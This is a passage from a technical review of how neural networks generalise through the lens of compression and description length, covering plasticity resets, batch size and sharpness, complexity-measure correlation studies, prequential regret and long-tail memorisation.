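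The method for random labels slows the change down, but it also makes the network unlearn the old labels before it learns the new ones. Halfway through, the target for every image is a probability of 10% for each of the ten classes, and the network cannot fit that target while still giving the old labels. The improvement could come from this unlearning rather than from the gradual change. The cipher experiments mixed examples from the two tasks, which also preserved plasticity but has no such unlearning period. They are therefore stronger evidence that gradual change itself helps.

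Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can keep the weights at the bottom of a valley in the loss if the valley moves slowly. The proof assumes that each new loss function is the old one with its weights slightly transformed. The new valley is then exactly as deep as the old one, so a good solution to the new task always exists nearby. Real changes to the data may not meet this assumption, and there is no reason to expect that a new set of random labels would.

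The experiments support the narrower conclusion that standard tests can overstate plasticity loss when real data changes slowly. The warm-start problem remains, because it occurs even when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

### Partial resets

Training a new network from random weights restores plasticity but discards everything the old network learned. Ash and Adams proposed a compromise called shrink and perturb, which scales the weights down and adds random noise. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, used a version that moves each weight part of the way back to its starting value:

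$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0.$$

Here λ sets the strength of the reset, and θ₀ is the network's initial weights. At λ = 0.8, only a fifth of each trained weight remains. This was the strongest setting they tried, and it worked best in all eight of their image experiments, so keeping more of the trained weights apparently hurt more than it helped.

FIRE avoids choosing λ. For each table of weights W, it finds the closest table whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1:

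$$\min_{\widetilde W}\ \|W-\widetilde W\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \widetilde W^\top \widetilde W = I.$$

The exact solution is W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), which keeps the directions along which W transforms its input but makes them all equally strong. Scaling W down and then repeatedly replacing it with 1.5W − 0.5W(WᵀW) approximates this solution. Over four steps, a direction with strength 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and almost exactly 1. In transformers, Han and colleagues apply this only to weights that determine which parts of the input attend to one another.

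This almost reverses low-rank compression, since weak directions become as strong as dominant ones. Han and colleagues prove that, under assumptions such as evenly spread inputs, weights close to this form limit the sharpness of the loss, keep the effective rank high and prevent units from becoming much less active than others in their layer. The calculation strengthens small differences between columns, but it would not separate exact duplicates because it treats identical columns identically.

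In the warm-start test, networks trained on 10% of the images for 1,000 epochs and then on all of them for 100. FIRE gave the best predictions on new images for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, DASH did better. DASH shrinks weights according to how well their directions agree with the gradient. It took 69 seconds in a speed test, compared with 0.06 seconds for FIRE.

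The table combines these results with those of Liu and Mou. The two studies used different tasks, so the table shows where each repair worked but does not strictly rank the repairs.

| Repair | Fitting new random labels | Predicting new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights | Almost perfect in a large convolutional network, but failed in a smaller fully connected one | Worked with rearranged pixels, failed on ciphers |
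| Penalty on the strongest directions in each weight table | Worked on text, unstable on images | Worked with rearranged pixels and ciphers |
| Replacing inactive units | Partly worked on images, poor on text | Worked with rearranged pixels, poor on ciphers and after warm-starting |
| Shrink and perturb | Worked on text, unstable on images | Worked with rearranged pixels and ciphers, and usually less well than FIRE after warm-starting |
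| FIRE | Not tested on random labels | Best in two of three warm-start tests |

Replacing inactive units helped some networks fit new data but did little to improve predictions after warm-starting. Restoring a network's ability to fit new data therefore does not necessarily restore its ability to generalise. Unlike a single reset, penalties continue to restrict the weights while the network learns, and in the FIRE experiments two of them slowed training on the new data.

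How much of the old network to keep depends on how useful its knowledge still is. Han and colleagues trained a language model with about 100 million weights on Wikipedia text, then on a mixture of that text and web pages. Longer training in the first phase made the second phase less successful, but starting again from random weights was worse still. FIRE did better than either, even after the longest first phase. In image experiments where the dataset grew in stages, a full reset restored plasticity but caused a sharp temporary fall in accuracy, which FIRE largely avoided. In all these experiments the network kept training on the old data, so they do not show how much it would forget without that data.

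### Memorised early examples

A common explanation for poor predictions after warm-starting is that the network memorises the first examples and cannot forget them. Liu and Mou mention this explanation, and DASH was designed to remove memorised noise. The experiments described here support the explanation only indirectly. Lyle and colleagues measured changes in features, and Han and colleagues measured changes in weights and the sharpness of the loss. Neither set of measurements shows whether a prediction depends on a particular early image.

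The scores reported for Liu and Mou's random-label tasks measure how well a network memorises the current labels, not how many old labels it still reproduces. The falling scores are therefore evidence that a network can lose the ability to memorise, which is almost the opposite of the usual explanation for warm-starting.

Researchers could test this directly by giving some of the early images wrong labels, correcting those labels before the second phase, and counting how many of the wrong labels the network still predicts afterwards. Comparing the result with that of a network that never saw the wrong labels would separate memorised answers from ordinary mistakes.

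## Experiments that vary the batch size

Large batches can harm predictions even when the labels are correct and the data come from a single source. Each gradient step uses the average gradient over a batch of training examples, and engineers like large batches because many processors can share the work. But in image classification, networks trained with large batches have often classified new images less accurately than those trained with small batches, even though both fitted their training labels.

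According to the compression account, the noise in small-batch gradient estimates steers training towards flat solutions, which have short descriptions because we can store their weights at low precision. Large batches should therefore lead to longer descriptions and worse predictions.

### Noise, flatness and bits

The random error in a gradient step has a variance proportional to η²/M, where η is the learning rate and M is the batch size. Raising the batch size from 256 to 5,000 at the same learning rate makes the typical error 4.4 times smaller. A large error can throw the weights out of a narrow valley in the training loss, but it barely changes the loss in a wide valley. Noisy training should therefore tend to settle in wide valleys.

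To convert width into bits, consider one weight at the bottom of a valley. Moving it by δ raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature. If we accept a rise of Δ, we can round the weight by up to δ = √(2Δ/h) in either direction. Naming a grid point in a range of width R then takes about

$$\log_2\frac{R}{2\delta} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{hR^2}{8\Delta}\ \text{bits}.$$

Doubling the tolerated rounding error saves one bit per weight, and so does dividing the curvature by four. Either change shortens the description of a network with a million weights by a million bits. PAC-Bayes bounds give flat solutions the same saving.

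### Sharper solutions from larger batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training set. They used the Adam optimiser throughout, repeated each run from five random starting points, and continued until the loss stopped improving.

To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest training loss in a small box around the final weights, where each weight w could move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). They reported the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss. The table gives averages over the five runs. TIMIT is a collection of recorded speech.

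| Network and dataset | Test accuracy (%), batch of 256 | Test accuracy (%), batch of 10% | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, batch of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 29.9 | 259 |
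| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points and made the solutions roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. For the deep CIFAR-10 network, a sharpness of 925 means that a tiny change in the weights can raise the loss from almost zero to about 9. Giving all ten classes equal probability would produce a loss of 2.3.

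Test accuracy was worse above a certain batch size, about 500 for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and about 15,000 for the speech network. Stopping training early would not have helped, because test accuracy did not peak and then fall, as it does when a network memorises wrong labels. Keskar and colleagues also trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs and started a large-batch run from the weights saved after each epoch. The runs that started after only a few epochs still ended in sharp solutions with poor test accuracy.

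Keskar and colleagues connect these results to MDL, but they did not measure description length, and their sharpness values are a poor substitute for it. They searched for the change in the weights that most increased the loss, whereas rounding errors are not chosen to increase it. They also found that the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of directions. If those directions are 100 times as curved and the rest are unchanged, describing a network with a million weights takes about 166,000 more bits, compared with 3.3 million more if every direction were 100 times as curved.

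Data augmentation and two other changes to training recovered some of the accuracy lost with large batches, but the solutions remained relatively sharp. This also casts some doubt on sharpness as the cause of the lower accuracy.

### Taking as many steps as small-batch training

With 50,000 training images, one epoch takes 391 steps with batches of 128 but 13 with batches of 4,096. Networks trained for the same number of epochs therefore take far fewer steps when the batches are large. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argue that this causes the loss of accuracy with large batches.

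They found that the distance between the weights and their starting point grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, for every batch size. Physicists see the same slow growth when a particle moves randomly over a rugged landscape, because the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. If flat regions are wide and lie far from the start, reaching them takes many steps.

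Hoffer and colleagues made three changes to large-batch training:

- They raised the learning rate in proportion to √M, which keeps η²/M constant.
- They changed batch normalisation, a method that rescales signals inside the network using averages over the batch, so that it took those averages over small groups of examples.
- They extended training until it had as many steps as the small-batch run.

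In one example, the first two changes cut the loss of accuracy from about 5% to between 1% and 2%, and adding the third eliminated it. This takes much more computation, because matching the number of steps with batches 32 times as large means processing 32 times as many examples.

This explanation may still apply to Keskar and colleagues' results, even though they trained until the loss stopped improving. Hoffer and colleagues found that a network could keep benefiting from a high learning rate long after its validation error had levelled off. The benefit became visible only when they lowered the learning rate, so a run that ends when the loss levels off may end too soon.

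Hoffer and colleagues kept η²/M constant, which gave each large-batch step as much random error as a small-batch step, so their experiment does not show that noise is unimportant. Multiplying each example's gradient by a suitable random number worked about as well as raising the learning rate. Dropout and deliberately noisy labels, which add noise with a different distribution, did not help. Hoffer and colleagues also assume that flat solutions predict better, so they do not test that part of the compression account.

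In *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022) doubt that these repairs always work. They cite reports that the loss of accuracy persists with unlimited training, and that adjusting the learning rate does not remove it for very large batches. They propose another cause, based on a table of a layer's outputs for one batch, with a row for each unit and a column for each example. As the batch grows, some combinations of columns nearly cancel out, which they argue makes the best weights harder to find.

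The smallest singular value of a table measures how close its columns come to cancelling. For a random table with m rows and n columns, it is about √m − √n. With a row for each of 1,000 units and a column for each example in the batch, it falls from 21.6 for 100 examples to 1.6 for 900. This happens even if the network's weights stay the same, so part of any correlation between batch size and this measure comes from the size of the table.

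### One function with many sharpness values

Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection to sharpness in 2017. In a network with ReLU units, we can multiply the weights entering a unit by a positive number c and divide the weights leaving it by c. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the curvature of the loss changes.

Suppose a single unit has output y = w · max(0, ax) and is trained on one input, x = 1, with a target of 1 and a loss of ½(y − 1)². At a solution with aw = 1, the loss has a curvature of w² with respect to a and a² with respect to w. If both weights are 1, both curvatures are 1. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing w by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but the curvatures become 0.01 and 100. The sharpness measure used by Keskar and colleagues reduces this effect by allowing larger changes to larger weights, but in this example it would still rise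 about ninefold.

This matters less for compression, as the formula for code length shows. After the change, we can round a ten times as coarsely, which saves 3.3 bits, but must store w ten times as precisely, which adds 3.3 bits. If each weight has its own grid spacing and the ranges stay the same, the total is unchanged. The Gaussian code that corresponds to weight decay uses more bits for the unbalanced weights, because a² + w² rises from 2 to about 100. But since both versions compute the same function, a sender can always transmit the one with the shorter code.

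Sharpness is therefore an unreliable guide to description length unless we fix the scale of the weights. Keskar and colleagues did not rescale their networks, and they started training from the same kind of random weights for both batch sizes, so the large differences in sharpness they found may still be real. We can't, however, read them as differences in bits. Whether sharpness predicts test error across many networks is a separate question that requires larger comparisons.

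### Tuning and full-batch training

Comparisons of batch sizes also depend on how carefully the experimenters tune the training settings for each size. In 2018, Christopher Shallue and colleagues trained several kinds of networks and tuned the settings separately for each batch size. They found no evidence that larger batches worsened predictions on new data. They argued that differences in tuning and computing budget largely explain why earlier studies disagreed.

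Full-batch training is the extreme case, because it has no noise from choosing a batch. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained on CIFAR-10 with full batches and explicit regularisation, and reached test performance comparable to small-batch training. They suggest that full-batch training seems difficult partly because researchers have spent far more effort tuning small-batch methods.

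The result shows that a model can predict well without gradient noise. It does not refute the idea that flatness helps, because the regularisation favoured flat solutions. A large learning rate can also keep training out of narrow valleys without any noise. In a valley with curvature h, one full-batch step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by |1 − ηh|, so the weights move further away whenever ηh is greater than 2.

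In the arithmetic experiments, too, full-batch training found the rule for modular addition, even though it fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones.

### Compressing networks trained without gradient noise

If noise leads to short descriptions, networks trained with full batches should be harder to compress. Lotfi and colleagues tested this with the same compression method they used for their error bounds, but without regularisation designed to favour flatness. They tried three or four strengths of weight decay for each full-batch network. The table gives their upper limits on test error, in per cent.

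| Network and dataset | Small batches | Full batch, best weight decay | Full batch, worst weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 11.6 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 65.8 |

Lotfi and colleagues conclude that gradient noise is not needed to explain why networks generalise. The first two rows support this, because the best full-batch results differ from the small-batch ones by about as much as the same bound varied when it was recalculated, roughly 0.5 points. They also found a slightly better bound with full batches (8.7%) than with small ones (9.0%) for a network trained first on photographs of house numbers and then on MNIST.

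The small convolutional network, which gave the best CIFAR-10 bound in the main experiments, is an exception. Its bound was 3.2 points worse with full batches. Noise from small batches may have helped it find a more compressible solution, but the two runs also differed in optimiser and number of steps. The small-batch run used Adam for 500 epochs, which is about 195,000 steps if the batches had 128 images. The full-batch run used ordinary gradient descent for 3,000 epochs of one step each. The bound also combines training error with compressed size, so it can be worse even when the network compresses just as well.

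Stronger weight decay did not make these networks more compressible. For the small convolutional network, the bound rose from 61.4% to 63.6% and then to 65.8% as weight decay increased from 0.0001 to 0.001 and then to 0.01.

In 2021, Melih Barsbey and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect noise to help compression. When the learning rate is large relative to the batch size, the weights can settle into a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few weights are very large and most are small. They proved that removing the small weights then changes the network very little, provided the network is wide enough for its weights to behave almost independently.

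For example, if the sizes of 1,000 weights fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the largest 100 account for 99.5% of the sum of squares. If the weights are Gaussian, the largest 100 account for only about 44%. Recording which 100 weights to keep takes fewer than 470 bits, far less than storing the other 900 would take.

This theory describes one way that noise can shorten a description. Under the theory, training without noise can still give a short description, and the results of Lotfi and colleagues suggest that it often does.

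### Language models that see most text once

Image classifiers usually train on the same examples many times, but large language models train on most of their text about once, so each new batch tests the model on new text. The sum of the losses measured before each update, converted to bits, is the prequential code length of the training text. A batch size that makes the model learn more slowly per word therefore makes this code longer, even if the model never overfits.

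The usual way to describe this cost is the critical batch size. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI derived an approximate trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given loss:

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{M_c}{M}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1+\frac{M}{M_c}\right).$$

Here M is the batch size and M_c is its critical value. When M is far below M_c, the gradient estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps and uses few extra examples. When M is far above M_c, the estimate is already accurate, and enlarging the batch improves it very little. At M = M_c, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. At M = 10M_c, it takes 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but 11 times the minimum number of examples.

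The critical batch size changes during training. William Merrill and colleagues measured it directly in 2025 for the OLMo language models. It was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. They then trained a model with a billion weights, starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grew. This took 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss.

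Martin Marek and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained stably with batches as small as a single sequence, and that small batches performed at least as well as large ones for the same amount of computation. They had to adjust the Adam optimiser, which keeps a running average of squared gradients. If each step replaces 5% of that average with batches of 512, it should replace only about 0.01% with batches of one, so that the average covers the same amount of text. Keeping the large-batch setting would make small batches look worse than they are.

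In a single pass through the data, batches that are too large mainly waste data and computation. A model trained with them on a fixed amount of text may predict new text worse because it has learned less, rather than because it has overfitted. When training repeats its data, as fine-tuning often does, the model can overfit, and the results from image classifiers become more relevant.

### Batch size and memorised facts

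There is little evidence on how batch size affects memorisation in language models. Two experiments from 2026 compare batch sizes, but something else also changes in both.

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) continued training a Pythia model with 160 million weights on ordinary text mixed with facts about invented creatures. For 5,000 steps, every batch contained four sequences of these facts. They measured memorisation by the probability the model gave to a creature's property when the two had appeared together in training. Since the words were invented, the ordinary text could not have supplied the answer.

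One experiment compared batches of 32 sequences with batches of 1,024. With the larger batches, the model gave lower probabilities to the facts it had seen, which suggests that it memorised less. It was also slower to learn that related creatures tend to share properties, so the larger batches did not simply shift it from memorising to generalising.

The model saw the invented facts equally often in both runs, but their share of the training text fell from 2–4% to about 0.1%, so each fact had far less influence on the averaged step. Sobotka and colleagues attribute the difference to this dilution, but the comparison can't separate dilution from any effect of gradient noise.

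At the other extreme, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on one example at a time in *TRAP*. One dataset consisted of clinical cases, each with an invented patient identifier. To test memorisation, they removed the case description and scored each diagnosis given only the identifier. They then measured how well these scores separated training diagnoses from held-out ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

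A single pass with one step per clinical case caused as much memorisation as 70 epochs with batches of 16 at the same learning rate. On student essays containing personal details, several epochs with batches of eight caused more memorisation than a single pass with one step per essay. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that a step on one clinical case gives that case the whole update instead of a sixteenth of it. In an essay, the sensitive details are only a few words of a long document, so the model retains little of them after one step.

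In a stricter version, they undid every step that failed to improve predictions on validation data. This cancelled almost all the steps after the first few, so the model barely changed. A step on a single example apparently improves the model's predictions mostly on that example.

Their experiments with learning rates are stronger evidence against the idea that noise leads to short solutions. At a fixed batch size, a higher learning rate makes the steps noisier, so the model should memorise less. Instead, memorisation rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series of runs. It was also higher at higher learning rates when they compared models with equal training loss, although the difference was small when they measured each model against a reference model trained on other data.

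Ustaomeroglu and colleagues have not tested why this happens, but they suggest that a larger step leaves more of an example's details in the weights before updates from other examples can erase them. The noise in a small-batch gradient comes from differences between the batch and the rest of the data, so a noisy step also moves the model towards fitting the details of the examples in that batch.

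## Correlations between compression and generalisation over many networks

Keskar and colleagues tested only six networks, and a measure that predicts the effect of batch size may fail when some other setting changes. Larger studies train hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings and compute a complexity measure for each, such as sharpness, weight norm or estimated description length. They then check whether networks with higher values have larger generalisation gaps.

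A common score for this is Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} - \text{pairs ranked wrongly}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the measure puts all the networks in the same order as the generalisation gap does, −1 if it reverses that order, and close to 0 if the measure and the gap are unrelated.

A high score shows that the measure predicts the gap for networks like those in the collection. It doesn't show that reducing the measure would narrow the gap, because a training setting may affect both separately. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a linear classifier. Multiplying all its weights by ten makes the norm ten times as large but doesn't change its predictions. The norm after training can still help predict the error, because it depends on how well separated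 the two classes are.

Pooling networks with different settings can also hide a measure's failures. Suppose two shallow networks have complexity values of 1 and 2 and generalisation gaps of 11% and 10%, while two deep ones have values of 8 and 9 and gaps of 21% and 20%. The measure ranks four of the six pairs correctly, so τ is 0.33, even though it ranks the two networks at each depth in the wrong order.

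### Measures that fail in some settings

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three choices for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They stopped training every network at the same low loss, because differences in training loss would otherwise have helped predict the generalisation gap.

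They calculated τ for all the networks together and for small groups of networks that differed in only one setting. The table gives τ for five of their roughly 40 measures, with the values for the small groups averaged.

| Measure | All networks | Only batch size varies | Only dropout varies | Only depth varies | Only weight decay varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 |
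| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.24 | −0.52 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.36 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Sharpness scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The sharpness bound had a respectable pooled score of 0.40, but its ranking was more often wrong than right when only dropout changed. More dropout usually narrowed the generalisation gap but raised the bound. Weight norm had almost no relation to the gap overall. The PAC-Bayes bound, the closest of the five to a description length, did moderately well except when dropout or width varied.

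Scaled sharpness had a positive score for every setting. Jiang and colleagues also ran a stricter test of how much each measure helps identify which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap when up to two settings are already known. Scaled sharpness did best, but in the hardest case it provided only about 5% of the missing information.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to averaging, because a theory that holds on average can still be wrong in particular cases. They trained ten networks for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size. For each pair of combinations that differed in one setting, they recorded how often each of 24 measures wrongly predicted the direction in which the generalisation gap would change. Every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair.

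One PAC-Bayes measure based on flatness did well when depth increased from three blocks of layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Changes in width were hard to test because the generalisation gap differed by more than the measurement noise in only 328 of 4,000 comparisons.

Judging a measure by a single failure is harsh, and Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. The worst cases help to find the limits of a theory, which an average would hide.

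### Sharpness in larger models

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested sharpness on newer networks, including transformers for images and text. They used adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size and so avoids the rescaling problem that Dinh's team raised.

Among 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Across the study, sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some experiments and harmed it in others. In several cases, sharper networks did consistently better on test data from a different source.

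This weakens the case for flatness as a general explanation. It affects the compression account less directly, because Andriushchenko and colleagues did not compress any of the networks.

### Prequential regret

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, used a measure based on code length. They take the prequential code length of the training labels and subtract the code length of the same labels under the final network:

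$$R = L_{\text{preq}} - \hat L.$$

R is called the prequential regret. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the learning curve and the final network's loss when loss is plotted against the number of examples seen.

R is meant to measure the number of bits needed to describe the network itself. A receiver who decodes all the labels can repeat the training and obtain the same weights, so the message must contain the information needed to reconstruct them. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this code to compress the MNIST training labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length of a plain list. Subtracting the bits that the final network would need to encode the labels should leave the bits for the network, but this needs a proof because every bit in the message encodes a label and none is set aside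 for the weights.

Yang and colleagues prove a version of it under one condition. Imagine keeping the training images X fixed, drawing their labels Y again from the source, and retraining each time. Several lists of labels might lead to the same weights θ. Let T(Y | X, θ) be the probability of the actual labels among all the lists that lead to those weights, and let Q_θ(Y | X) be the probability that the final network gives to the actual labels. The condition is

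$$Q_\theta(Y \mid X) \ge T(Y \mid X, \theta).$$

For example, a network that assigns each of 15,000 labels a probability of 99.9% assigns the whole list a probability of about one in 3.3 million. Someone who knew the weights and the images would be at least that uncertain about the labels.

According to the paper, the condition fails when a network underfits, because Q_θ is too small. It also fails under strong memorisation, because the weights almost identify the labels and T is close to one. The theorem is therefore unlikely to cover a network that interpolates many randomly wrong labels. Nobody can calculate T for a realistic network, so Yang and colleagues could not check the condition directly.

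If the condition holds, the average regret satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge I(\theta; Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{\text{preq}}).$$

Here P is the true distribution of the labels given the images, and Q_preq is the distribution used for the prequential code. Yang and colleagues interpret the mutual information I(θ; Y | X), which Nikolaou calls stored information, as the description length of the weights. But this quantity cannot exceed the uncertainty of the labels given the images, so it is close to zero on a benchmark with nearly clean labels, however complicated the network is. The regret on such a benchmark must therefore come almost entirely from poor predictions early in training.

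### A bound that excludes nothing

The Occam bound requires a code fixed before the training images are drawn, but this code depends on those images. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a fixed pool of examples and splitting it at random into training and test sets. Their code then has to record the split as well as the weights.

Recording the split uses too many bits for the bound to be informative. Suppose there are two training and two test examples, and the network gets both training examples right and both test examples wrong. There are six possible splits, so a random split would put both mistakes in the test set with probability one sixth. The bound for deterministic training rules out only outcomes with a probability below a threshold, which here is at most one sixth of δ/2, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. One sixth is above this threshold, so the bound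 cannot rule out a test error of 100%. The same calculation works for any number of examples and any training error, so the bound never gives a useful guarantee, even if the regret is zero.

### The correlations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The experiments do not depend on that bound. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks, each on 15,000 images. They combined three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes, and ran each of the 27 combinations 20 times with different random seeds or images. For CIFAR-100, they trained 99 networks on all 50,000 images and varied depth, weight decay and dropout one at a time.

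To calculate the prequential code, they divided each training set into up to 40 blocks of increasing size. They trained a network on the blocks so far, measured its loss on the next block, then added that block to the training data and continued training the same network.

Pearson correlations measure how closely the points follow a straight line. On CIFAR-10, regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with both the gap in loss and the gap in error rate. An estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with the same two gaps. A measure that combined information in the weights with information in a layer's outputs did better, at 0.84 and 0.72. On CIFAR-100, the correlations for regret were also above 0.9.

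The figures for the alternatives come from a 2023 paper by Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues, who used the same grid of settings. Yang and colleagues copied its method of choosing images but did not recalculate the figures on their own networks. They say information in the weights scored poorly because it is hard to estimate, so the comparison doesn't show that the quantity itself is a bad predictor. The CIFAR-10 correlations exclude networks with training accuracy of 85% or less.

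Three CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret. All three were small, were trained with very strong weight decay, and underfitted so badly that their training accuracy was below 25%. A description length cannot have a negative upper limit, and Yang and colleagues exclude these cases from the theorem. The three networks also had small generalisation gaps, because they did badly on training and test images alike, so a small gap alone does not show that a network predicts well.

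### Predictions on labels not yet seen

Prequential regret needs no separate test set, but only because each block serves as a test set for the network trained on the earlier blocks. With 40 blocks on CIFAR-10, the last block contains about 12% of the images, and the network that predicts its labels was trained on the other 88%. Ordinary cross-validation also predicts the error on new data without extra examples.

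We would therefore expect a high correlation even if short descriptions had nothing to do with good generalisation. Jiang and colleagues did not allow complexity measures to use validation data, and Dziugaite and colleagues point out that held-out error predicts generalisation accurately but explains almost nothing about it.

As a defender of the compression account could point out, a short prequential code means predicting well after few examples. The correlation therefore confirms that networks which generalise well from part of the data also generalise well from all of it. A more informative test would compare how well regret and the loss on the last block alone predict the gap. If regret did no better, the rest of the code length would add nothing to the prediction.

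### Excess description length

The overlap between regret and the gap becomes exact when we compare regret with a similar measure that does use a test set. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define excess description length (EDL) as

$$\mathrm{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n \times \text{test loss},$$

where n is the number of training examples and the test loss is the final network's average loss on new examples, in bits. Regret subtracts n times the training loss instead. With the same prequential code, the two are therefore related by

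$$\frac{R}{n} = \frac{\mathrm{EDL}}{n} + (\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}).$$

The term in brackets is the generalisation gap in loss, so the correlation of 0.92 is partly a correlation of the gap with itself. For example, if the prequential code takes 1.5 bits per label, the final training loss is 0.1 and the test loss is 0.9, then the regret is 1.4 bits per label, made up of an EDL of 0.6 and a gap of 0.8.

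Donoway and colleagues designed EDL to measure how much useful structure a language model learns during fine-tuning, and in particular to tell whether fine-tuning teaches a new ability or brings out one the model already had. EDL should therefore exclude memorised noise. A network that fits all of 50,000 random ten-class labels has a regret of at least about 166,000 bits, but Donoway and colleagues argue that its expected EDL is zero.

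Their argument assumes that the test loss stays at the guessing level, about 3.3 bits per label. But Attri and Guth found that networks trained on random labels became more confident about new images. A network that assigns 91% probability to one class and 1% to each of the other nine has an average loss of about 6 bits on random test labels, so its EDL would be well below zero. Donoway and colleagues do allow for negative EDL when training continues so long that predictions get worse.

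EDL cannot predict the generalisation gap from training data alone, because calculating it requires the test loss. It is more useful alongside regret, because together they separate what carries over to new examples from what only improves the fit to the training set.

### Conditions missing from the collections

None of these collections included networks trained on deliberately wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues left out random labels because they considered them an artificial way to vary generalisation, and Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only networks with the same training data. No study changed the source of the data during training, although Andriushchenko and colleagues tested some networks on data from other sources. Several studies varied weight decay, which changes the width of the corresponding Gaussian prior, but none set out to compare priors that match the data with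 priors that do not.

The collections only partly covered batch size. Dziugaite and colleagues did not vary it, and the largest batch in the study by Jiang and colleagues had 128 images. Yang and colleagues went up to 1,024 on CIFAR-10, about 7% of each training set, which is close to the 10% that Keskar and colleagues used. But Yang's team reports only pooled correlations, which could hide a reversal for batch size like the one Jiang's team found for dropout.

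## Measurements of memorisation when the facts are rare

Correct labels can also be hard to compress. If a set of animal photographs contains a single pangolin, the other photographs may give no clue to its name. A network can then get the label right only by storing it, which takes as many bits as storing a random label.

### One example of each kind

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few are common, and a long tail of others are rare, so a training set contains many subpopulations with only one example. Feldman assumes that the learner often can't predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example. He measures how far a learner memorises the label y_i of a training input x_i by

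$$\Pr[\text{predicts } y_i \text{ after training on all the data}] - \Pr[\text{predicts } y_i \text{ after training without example } i].$$

Memorising an example's label is useful if its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the data, where n is the number of training examples, because similar examples will probably turn up later. If the subpopulation is much rarer, memorising the label barely helps. A learner can't tell from a single example how common its subpopulation is, so it can't store the useful labels without storing useless ones too.

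Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a coin toss decides the label of each subpopulation. Half the data come from 500 subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a thousand, and half from 500,000, each with a frequency of one in a million. About 684 subpopulations will appear exactly once in the training set. About 184 of these have the higher frequency, and they account for 18.4% of new examples. The other 500 account for 0.05%. A learner that memorises every label has an error of about 34%, all from subpopulations it has never seen. A learner that guesses the labels of the 684 and memorises the rest has an error of about 43%.

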